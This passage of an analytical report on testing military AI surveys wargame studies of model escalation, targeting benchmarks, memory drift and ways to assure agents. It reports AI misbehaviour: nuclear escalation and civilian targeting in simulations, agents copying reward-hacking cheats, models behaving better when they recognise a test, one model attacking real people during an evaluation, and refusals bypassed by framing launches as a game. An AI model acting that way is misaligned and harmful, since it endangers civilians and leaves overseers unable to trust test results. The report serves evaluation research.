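The total number of civilian deaths matters as well as the rate per strike. If a tool halves the civilian deaths per strike but lets a force carry out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by 50%. Supporters of the tool could reply that the extra strikes save lives by shortening the war. They would then need to estimate how long the war would have lasted with fewer strikes, which is much harder than counting the dead.

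## Consequences that depend on the adversary's response

Whether extra strikes shorten a war or widen it depends largely on how the enemy responds. Escalation, an increase in the scale or violence of a conflict, can start with a strike that does little physical harm. Suppose one of the imaginary munitions mistakes a mobile missile launcher for a tank. Losing the launcher changes little if it carries conventional missiles, but if it carries nuclear ones, the same explosion may lead the enemy to think that an attempt to disarm it has begun, and to fire its remaining nuclear missiles while it still can.

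The harm that follows a strike comes from one's own weapons and from the enemy's response. Warhead size, fuel and ammunition limit the harm from one's own weapons. The only worst-case bound on the harm from the response is the harm the enemy could do with everything it has.

A statistical bound would need an estimate of how likely each side is to answer, and small errors in that estimate matter a lot. Suppose each side answers the other's last attack with probability q and otherwise stops. The average number of attacks, counting the first, is then

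1 / (1 − q).

If each attack has probability q of provoking another, the expected number of attacks is 10 when q is 0.9 and 20 when q is 0.95. If each retaliatory attack also does 20% more harm than the one before it, then at q = 0.9 the expected harm from each step is 8% larger than from the last (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). In that case, only the size of the arsenals limits the total expected harm.

There are few historical cases from which to estimate q. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) quotes the strategists Freedman and Michaels, who write that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens and depends on how threats are communicated and understood". The enemy may also use AI to interpret events and propose responses, and testers can't get access to that system to see how it responds to theirs. Researchers have instead had language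 models play both sides of fictional crises.

### Early experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early experiment. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), language-model agents played eight countries over 14 simulated days and chose from a fixed list of 27 actions. Each simulation began with an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation. All five models escalated in some way, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

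In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts a US–China crisis scenario without nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that their answers shifted when the scenario changed. Both experiments used models that are long out of date.

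### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through protests, conventional attacks and nuclear threats to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Payne gave each action a score from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions of the actions. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion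 to the gap between the two scores, and a large enough lead won the game.

In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side took an action that scored at least as high as limited nuclear use. Payne calls this tactical nuclear use, but two of the higher-scoring actions are only threats to attack cities, so a side could count without using a nuclear weapon. Payne's text suggests that on three occasions a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if nobody used one later in those games, 17 of the 21 games (81%) would still include actual use.

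The next table gives the figures for each model. Every model made 14 appearances, because a game against itself counts twice.

| Model | Limited nuclear use or higher | Threat to attack cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column covers one deliberate choice and two accidents. Gemini chose all-out war by the fourth turn of a scenario in which each side feared a first strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but accidents twice turned its less extreme actions into all-out war. The simulation gave each action at a nuclear level a 5–15% chance of coming out one to three steps higher than intended. In one of the two accidents, GPT-5.2 had ordered several tactical strikes, which it called "controlled" and "strictly limited".

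A tester who looked only at GPT-5.2's choices could have reported that it never chose all-out nuclear war. Removing this option from its list wouldn't have prevented either event. If a side spends ten turns at a nuclear level with a 10% chance of an accident each time, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%. Limiting what a system may choose therefore only weakly limits what happens if the system is willing to operate close to that limit.

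The opponent also made a large difference. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, it was still fairly restrained and went no further than a demonstration explosion, but Claude launched a nuclear attack on a military base in GPT-5.2's homeland. Testing GPT-5.2 only against itself would have looked reassuring and missed this escalation.

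None of the models chose any of the eight conciliatory actions, even a symbolic one. The mildest action they took, returning their forces to where they had started, made up 7% of their choices. Threats and nuclear strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at a nuclear level.

### The effect of deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns, and the other 12 had to end within 12 to 20 turns. GPT-5.2 took an action at the level of limited nuclear use or higher in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight of its appearances with a deadline. It lost every game without a deadline against another model but won 75% of its deadline games. Claude escalated about as far in both conditions, but its win rate fell from 100% without a deadline to 33% with one, partly because it had learned to expect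 restraint from GPT-5.2.

In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that using nuclear weapons was extremely dangerous, but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won.

Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from the story's. In one deadline scenario, players read that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they read that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that they must consider all options. The mineral scenario is better evidence because its text doesn't mention nuclear weapons, yet GPT-5.2 used them in both its games in that scenario. Two games are very few, but the possibility that deadlines make nuclear use more likely is worrying. A headquarters in a real crisis will probably tell its software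 how much time is left, and a model that seemed cautious in tests without a deadline might then give different advice.

### Tests of targeting decisions

Other researchers have looked at what models choose to attack. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises in three regions with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He used four measures:

- The civilian target rate measures how often a model attacks civilian objects.
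- The dual-use target rate does the same for objects that serve both civilians and the military.
- The mean simulated non-combatant casualty value is the average civilian toll attached to the strikes a model chooses.
- The maximum value is the highest such toll.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates from 16.7% to 66.7%. Llama averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90, so the choice of model alone changed the number almost fourfold. The mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped early would have made the models look more careful than they were. Drinkall presents the study as a proof of concept and does not claim to predict how models adapted for military use would behave.

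*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. Each model had to propose a course of action. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law of war at 92% of the points where a legal constraint applied, GPT-5.4 Pro at 88.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85%. Three large open models scored between 76% and 82%, and three small models that can run on a laptop scored between 31% and 38.5%. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that these were protected.

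Compressing the small models to run on weaker hardware made them worse. Llama 3.2's compliance fell from 31% to 7.5% when the researchers stored its parameters in 4 bits each instead of 16. Drones have little room for computers, so a developer may have to compress a model to fit the aircraft. Tests run only on the full model would not show how well the compressed version performs.

Li and colleagues also found that a model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its legal judgement. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4% of the scenarios and Claude 8.1%, but Claude complied with the law more often. The three closed models refused scenarios from the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any of the similarly violent scenarios from the former Soviet Union.

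One weakness of the scoring is that the three language models that judged the answers were also among the nine being tested. Li and colleagues reply that the judges only applied checklists written by military lawyers. That leaves less room for favouritism, but if the judges and the tested models overlook the same kind of protected site, the score won't show the error.

### Asking the same question again

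Jensen and colleagues tested whether a model's answer reflects a stable tendency or just one run. Specialists wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model advised and adding sentences to the text. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the order of the options each time.

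In the escalation scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. They chose to threaten or use nuclear force in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model, but chose to use it in less than 2%.

All five answers to a prompt agreed only 43% of the time, and 24% of the time they were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in 10% of its answers to a question, five runs would miss this 59% of the time (0.9⁵). Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency doesn't imply restraint.

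Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect than changing the wording. Across all models, the share of nuclear options was 31% when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. The share rose by 4 to 8 percentage points for three of the eight models when sentences were added that said the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike.

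The language of a prompt can affect a model's decision. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models the same crisis and the same earlier moves in different languages, so only the language could explain a difference in the last decision. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. An allied headquarters that translates its prompts would therefore need to retest them.

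A large number of answers can overstate the evidence. Jensen and colleagues collected about 380,000 answers, but answers to the same scenario tend to be similar, so they treated the scenario as the unit of analysis, which leaves 76 units for escalation. Repeating a prompt shows how much the answers to it vary, but provides little evidence about crises that the scenarios don't cover.

Nuclear use was far rarer here than in Payne's games, although GPT-5.2 took part in both studies. Repeated decisions explain part of the gap. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If every decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of 31-decision games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). The rest of the gap probably comes from differences in the models, the stories and the rules.

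### Newer models

All three of the models Payne tested now have successors. The newest models in these studies are in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, where Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war on a scale from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. The average answer was 20.7, and for 17 of the 20 models the chance of success mattered more than any of the other four factors, including civilian deaths.

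Chupilkin then added one sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average fell to 7.3, and every model became less willing to fight. (The next section deals with systems that behave differently when they recognise a test.) He warns against reading the low scores as evidence that the models are safe for military use. His experiment also had no opponent and no second turn, so it doesn't show whether the newer models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released would play Payne's games any differently.

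### From the game to a war

The most direct challenge to Payne is *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026). League and Dawson ran their own games between two nuclear powers with a border dispute. In the first version, the AI players carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third version, they told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

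League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the game's objectives rather than the model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead attribute it to training texts, which are full of deterrence theory and coercion and contain much less about calming a crisis. With only a few runs of each version, League and Dawson admit that they can't tell which explanation is right. They also don't know whether it mattered that their players described moves freely, while Payne's chose from a menu.

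Both explanations could be partly true, and neither is very reassuring. Software that helps plan a campaign will usually have the commander's objective. A military can't rely on models to avoid escalating if they do so only when nobody asks them to win.

Still, Payne's prompts seem to invite aggression. One leader's profile describes a risk-taker given to dramatic gestures. The rules also reward the side that escalates further, and civilian deaths don't count against the winner. Payne replies that some historical grounding is useful because it lets models draw on their training, that each model played both leaders, and that the three behaved very differently with the same prompts. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they would use nuclear weapons as often with neutral prompts and other rules. A provocative prompt could make all three use them more often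 without removing the differences between the models.

The game format can also bypass safeguards. Touchent found that several models refused when he asked them directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. An officer who asks a model about a real situation might therefore get a refusal where the researchers got a launch, though the officer could try to avoid the refusal by describing the situation as an exercise.

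In several of these studies, a language model also decides what happens after each move. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, warns that models then determine both what the players attempt and what results, and that the model acting as umpire can itself cause escalation. Payne avoided this by calculating territory and losses with fixed rules, but he had to invent the rules.

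Payne's main result is informative despite the small number of games. Of the 21 games, 20 reached the level of limited nuclear use. If the games are independent, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 79% of games like these would reach that level. The sample is much too small to compare particular scenarios, because a model often played a given scenario only twice. Payne makes a similar point about the limits of his sample.

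Knowing what people would do in the same games would help a lot. If experts also turned to nuclear weapons in nearly every game, the result would be due more to the rules than to AI. League and Dawson note that wargames give human players a strong bias towards action too. Neither Payne's study nor the one by Jensen and colleagues has a human comparison. Jensen and colleagues say that experts disagree so much that they would have needed answers from a wide range of people.

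*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compares six models with groups of students who had received the same briefings and options in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round and 16% to 33% in the second. Each choice offered three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17% to 33% of the time, and by the second round the models did no better than that. Both the models and the students chose more severe actions as the exercises went on, though the students' increase was more moderate. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, so someone reading only their explanations might not have noticed how severe the actions had become.

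Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better imitation would solve the problem, arguing that even a model that mirrored human decisions in a wargame would not capture how strange people are. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) cautions that experiments like its own cannot replace history, expert surveys or studies with human subjects. This objection is strongest when a model stands in for an enemy leader, and weaker when the model in the game is the one a headquarters intends to use, because that model is not meant to imitate a person.

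### Why a simulation cannot set an upper limit

A single game in which a model launches a nuclear attack shows that it can do so with that prompt and those rules. A fielding authority can use such a result to reject the model, restrict its role or look for the cause. A good record is much weaker evidence. Claude never reached all-out war in 14 appearances, but by the zero-failure rule this supports an upper limit of only about 19% on how often it would do so.

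More games would lower that figure, but only for crises like the ones in the games. For the munition, testers could in principle count how often tractors appear in a landscape, but nobody can draw a random sample of future nuclear crises, which the enemy will help to shape. Testers who find a fault in a simulated vehicle can try to reproduce it on a range, but they can't reproduce a nuclear crisis that way.

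The errors could also overstate or understate the risk. Rules that reward escalation probably make models look more dangerous than they would be in use, while a model that behaves better when it suspects a test would look safer. Since nobody knows the size of either effect, the 95% in Payne's study is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the risk in a real crisis. Matlin reaches a similar conclusion and recommends using open-ended wargames to stress-test models that influence decisions, but not to prove the models safe.

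### What a better study would need

A better study would test the system the military plans to field, with its actual instructions, data and tools, because, as Jensen and colleagues point out, these can make a system behave differently from the basic model. The researchers would publish their rules and measures in advance and count threats separately from use.

Researchers would also vary deadlines, explicit objectives and menus of actions independently, since these are the main features suspected so far of affecting the results. Including or omitting each one gives eight versions of a game. With 20 games of each version, or 160 in total, researchers could compare 80 games that had a deadline with 80 that did not, and do the same for the other two features. By the usual statistical standards, that is about enough to distinguish nuclear use in 80% of games from 60%. The games would need to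 cover many different scenarios, because 160 runs of one scenario would mostly show what happens in that scenario.

The opponent should vary too. Eight models can form 36 pairings if each also plays itself, and 160 games for each pairing would total 5,760. Software can feasibly play that many, but experienced officers and diplomats could play only a small fraction. Even a few dozen games with them would show whether people behave differently under the same rules. Some of those games should put people against models, since a real opponent may not know whether it is facing a person or a model.

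Finally, these studies mostly measure what a model chooses, whereas seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scale AI, which developed NDM Bench with a Washington think tank, also opposes letting AI make such decisions (*Introducing NDM Bench*, 2026). The more likely danger is that a model's advice changes what a person decides. Researchers could measure this by giving the same crisis to two groups of officers and showing the model's recommendation to only one. About 80 officers in each group would be enough to detect an increase from 20% to 40% in the share who choose to escalate.

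## Systems that change after they are tested

Even a well-designed study describes a system only as it was when it was tested. The imaginary munition changes only when somebody loads new software, which leaves a record. An agent can change while it works, because it stores what it has seen, adjusts its priorities and exchanges text with other agents. A test result may therefore stop applying to an agent even if nobody has changed its code.

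### The August 2026 review

Richard and colleagues looked for assumptions about the system under test in established testing methods, using the 240 practices from 26 documents mentioned earlier. They counted a practice only if the document made clear what testers examined, at what stage of the system's life, and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, whom they found through personal contacts.

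Eight assumptions were kept, each stated or directly implied in the description of a method. Three concern whether testers can describe the system in advance, and one concerns whether a person can supervise it. The other four are that repeated runs are comparable, evidence stays current, the objective stays fixed, and parts behave the same once assembled.

Richard and colleagues concluded that agents weaken all eight, but they reasoned from how agents work and did not run experiments. Many of the remedies they discuss come from recent preprints or other industries, and nobody has validated these in military command. Public documents also leave out much of what testers do informally, so testers may already follow practices that seem to be missing.

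### Repeated runs

The zero-failure rule treats each run as an independent draw from a process that stays the same. Language models can give different answers to the same input, and agents vary more because each step depends on the one before. In one of Richard and colleagues' scenarios, two staffs give the same problem to the same planning system and get different plans, although neither staff has made a mistake. Judging each plan on its merits is not enough to judge the system, because testers also need to know how widely its plans vary.

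Memory can also make test runs depend on one another. Suppose a planning agent completes 300 runs without a failure, in 20 batches of 15, and each batch starts from its own set of stored notes. If the notes alone determine whether the agent fails, the 300 runs amount to only 20 tests, and the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 14%. Testers could avoid this by wiping the memory before every run, but then they would be testing an agent with an empty memory, while the one at headquarters may have months of notes.

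### How memory changes behaviour without an update

Militaries can usually keep test evidence current by freezing the software, recording its version and retesting after any declared change. This does not work for Richard and colleagues' naval agent, which tracks the ships and aircraft around a task group, because the agent passes its picture of them from one watch to the next. That picture includes both observations and the agent's own inferences, without marking which is which.

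Suppose a slow radar contact appears near a fishing ground on Monday, and the agent stores the note "contact 14 is a fishing boat". On Tuesday it relies on the note and sends the patrol aircraft elsewhere. On Wednesday it labels a second vessel a fishing boat because it is travelling with contact 14. The officer who takes over that evening sees two contacts labelled as fishing boats and cannot tell that nobody has looked at either. The model, instructions and tools have not changed since Monday, so nothing prompts a retest. If the agent stores 40 such inferences, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong, there is a 55% chance that at least one is wrong.

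Freezing the memory would keep the test valid, but an agent that can't remember Monday's contacts is not much use for maintaining the picture.

Experiments support the claim that memory can have this effect. In work that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers changed an agent's stored memory while keeping its tools and surroundings constant. They compared the results with those of an agent without memory and traced some of the first agent's habits to the stored material. Other researchers found that an agent's memory can hold both outdated information and its correction, and that the agent may be unable to determine which to use.

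The formula for conditional bounds shows how quickly changes after testing can weaken a limit on harm. Here the condition C is that the system still behaves like the one the testers examined. Suppose the tests support a limit of 0.1% on the probability of unacceptable harm, and each week there is a 2% chance of a change that invalidates them. After one week the overall limit is 2.1%. After 26 weeks it is about 41%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the tests no longer apply. Nobody knows the real weekly figure for a command agent, so an authority can't calculate an expiry date from this formula alone.

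### Shifting objectives

Testers judge behaviour against an objective, but an agent breaks its objective into smaller goals and revises them as events unfold. Richard and colleagues give the example of a coordination agent that reorders priorities across several levels of command. Such an agent might move fuel from one brigade to another because it responded sensibly to new intelligence or because it misread what the commander wants, and the order would look the same either way. Lower headquarters would then reassign their own units to fit, so a misreading would spread.

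Richard and colleagues found no accepted criterion for separating useful adaptation from drift. Studies they cite report that agents can gradually depart from an assigned goal during long tasks or under pressure, so short tests may miss this drift. Testers could make some progress with pairs of scenarios that differ in one fact. For example, a system that allocates fuel should move it if the new fact should change the priority, but not if the only difference is an irrelevant report.

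### Parts that work alone but not together

Engineers normally test components first, then focus on the connections between them. This works when a specification fixes what passes through each connection. But agents often communicate in ordinary prose that one agent writes during the mission and another interprets.

Richard and colleagues' planning agent delegates supply, strikes and intelligence collection to three other agents. Each may return an answer that is sound on its own but assumes different troop positions or a different timetable from the others. The supply plan might deliver fuel to a river crossing on Tuesday, while the strike option needs the vehicles across on Monday. Testing any one agent alone could not reveal this conflict. Staff officers used to catch such problems by talking to one another, but in this system software has replaced those conversations.

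An error can also seem more certain as agents relay it. A "possible launcher" in one report may become a "launcher" in the next summary and the reason for a strike in the one after that.

Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. This shows that adding up the test results of the parts can badly understate the risk, although the figure comes from deliberate misuse and so does not predict how often a headquarters would have trouble. Testing the whole team is also difficult, because the effects can be smaller than the variation between runs, as the reported effects were in seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents.

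### Detecting change in service

Testers can measure how much an agent's behaviour normally varies by running it many times on the same task, with the same model, tools and starting memory, and recording every step. Later behaviour outside that range is a sign that something has changed. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of plans that break a rule takes about 435 runs before the change and 435 after it.

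The baseline also has to stay fixed. Suppose a monitor compares each week with the previous one and raises an alarm if the share of rule-breaking plans rises by two percentage points. If the share rises by one point a week, it can go from 5% to 25% in 20 weeks without setting off the alarm.

The military can check whether a fielded agent has changed by keeping a frozen copy of the system, with the model, settings and memory it had when it passed its tests, and regularly giving the copy a sample of the agent's inputs. If their answers differ, the agent's accumulated memory is a likely reason. But some disagreement is normal. If two frozen copies disagree with each other on 12% of 200 inputs, and a frozen copy disagrees with the fielded agent on 15%, the gap between those rates could easily be chance. Even a large gap doesn't show which answers are better, because the fielded agent may have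 learned something true. The frozen copy may also request data that the fielded agent never requested, in which case the recorded inputs contain no reply.

To explain a change in an agent's behaviour, investigators need to know where and when each stored item originated and which agents it passed through. The software has to record this when it creates the item, which Richard and colleagues think deployed systems rarely do. Such a record would let the naval officer see that "fishing boat" was only a guess. The record can show which items the agent used, but not which of them changed its behaviour. Investigators can find that out by altering one item at a time and running the agent again.

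Somebody has to correct an error everywhere it has been copied. An analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab reportedly never reached the official target database. AI agents that summarise one another's work could leave many more uncorrected copies.

An authority can also decide in advance which events will trigger new tests. An expiry date is the simplest trigger because it works even if nobody has noticed a change. Other triggers could be a new model, a new tool or a measured shift in behaviour. Richard and colleagues favour reassessing the whole team whenever an agent joins, even if that agent has passed its own tests. Minor updates need not always trigger a reassessment. American regulators let makers of medical devices agree a limited range of changes beforehand, and a military could do the same. The main difficulty is deciding how large a shift in behaviour should trigger a retest,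 because nobody has validated a threshold.

### How cheating spreads among agents

Two studies from November 2026 directly tested whether agents behave differently in groups. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it and an agent could pass only by cheating. The agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy a test, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

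Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models. Most of the agents used one OpenAI model, which gave these results in several of the experiments:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
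| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

Rejection reduced the copying but did not stop it. One likely reason is that other agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the faulty test. Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the system had accepted the cheat. With a warning, 20% of agents copied a cheat that had no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

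The effect also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on their next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks may therefore remove much of the problem, though the agents would lose some useful context. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem.

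Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. Vaid notes that other researchers found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model, so the ranking may depend on the set-up.

These rates do not transfer to a headquarters, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The same mechanism might still operate there. Suppose planning software accepts a strike option only if it includes an estimate of civilian casualties, and there is no population data for the area. One agent enters zero, the software accepts the plan, and other agents find it in a shared folder and copy the zero. Tests of each agent alone could miss this copying. Testers could plant an accepted plan with a false zero and count how many agents copy it. The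 software could also check each estimate against data the agents can't see before accepting a plan, which is close to what Vaid recommends for code.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same model. In one task, the agents had to build software that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No software could meet both goals with the patients in the test, so the agents had to choose which to favour.

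With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five or less for the remaining two. In a second task, the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. In ten consulting tasks, one older model had a clear gap and most of the others had smaller ones. Results from a single agent, or from a team on a different task, would have been a poor guide to how a team would behave.

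The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams concentrated on their own modules and were less likely to run the complete program, notice that it missed patients, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, although a language model identified them from transcripts and may have made mistakes. The same behaviours explained the news results less well.

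Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it.

The study tested only Anthropic models and used the single agent's choice as the standard, though that choice isn't always right. Still, the conflict between safety and cost resembles one in targeting, where protecting civilians can compete with speed and military advantage. If one agent picks the target, another the weapon and a third the time, each may leave it to the others to protect a clinic next door. Appointing a safety lead would be easy, but testers would need to check that it works in the team the military plans to use. A lead that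 runs the same model as its teammates may also miss the same things they do, as the overlapping failures in Bhardwaj and colleagues' missions suggest.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an image classifier, a language model may recognise that it is being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

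The figure weakens any inference from a clean test record, though it does not prove that the model behaves differently in real use. The model may consider that it is being tested and then act as it would have anyway, or it may suspect a test just as often when the work is real. Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 tests, and considers that it might be in a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, the zero-failure rule supports a limit of 0.3% on the rate of harmful behaviour. If testers can't assume that, they can use only the other 40 cases as evidence of how the model acts when it suspects nothing, and the limit rises to 7.2%. Even those 40 may be unrepresentative, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

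Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In Chupilkin's experiment, telling 20 models that they were being tested for alignment made all of them less willing to start a war. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate at which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative.

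OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) report in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for test recognition, because they don't know in advance whether it will make a model look safer or less safe than it is in real use.

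Developers' own figures don't settle this either. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, but gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

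A model can also mistake real people for part of a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a cyberattack on people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Good behaviour under the same suspicion is weaker evidence, because the suspicion may have caused it.

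Military exercises make it harder to hide from an agent that it is being tested. Armed forces label exercise messages clearly so that nobody mistakes them for real orders, but an agent can also infer from the label that nothing is at stake. Testers could safely remove the label only on a closed network, where a stray message can't reach a real unit. They could also replay recorded traffic through a frozen copy of the agent, or connect the agent to live traffic and withhold its advice from commanders. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly lists simulated deployment and monitoring of real use alongside fixed tests. These methods give an agent fewer clues that it is in a test. But peacetime traffic contains few decisions about strikes, so the results would be better evidence of how the agent handles routine staff work than of how it would behave in a war.

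## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Test results, proofs and records of real use each give a fielding authority part of the evidence it needs. The authority has to combine them into a judgement that others can check, then decide whether the remaining doubt is acceptable.

### The assurance case

An assurance case is a written judgement of whether the evidence is enough. It consists of claims, evidence and the argument that links them. In the safety templates by Bloomfield and colleagues, a claim without a justification counts as an assumption.

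The claim "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test. Assessors therefore define it precisely, then divide it into smaller claims until each can be checked directly against evidence. For each division, they must also show that the smaller claims together establish the larger one. Otherwise, engineers could prove that the loitering munition stays inside its square and measure how often it mistakes tractors for tanks, but fail to account for the danger to people standing beside a real tank.

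Assessors then look for defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, such as a trial in which the munition attacked a tractor. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, such as every trial having taken place in summer. Undercutting defeaters are probably easier to ignore, because nothing has gone wrong yet. Assessors can look for them by writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe.

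There is no agreed method for adding up the doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues call this "very much a research topic" and say that assessors often have to make a qualitative judgement. But small doubts matter because they can add up to a large one. If assessors are 95% confident in each of six sub-claims, their confidence that all six are true could be as low as 70%.

### A case for the loitering munition

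Suppose a fielding authority wants to use the munition over farmland in daylight. Its top claim might be that a campaign of up to 1,000 launches will kill or injure at most 50 civilians on average, and that a fault that misdirects every munition will cause at most 20 wrongful attacks. Both numbers are invented, and a real authority would have to defend its own. The case might rest on these sub-claims:

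| Sub-claim | Evidence | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
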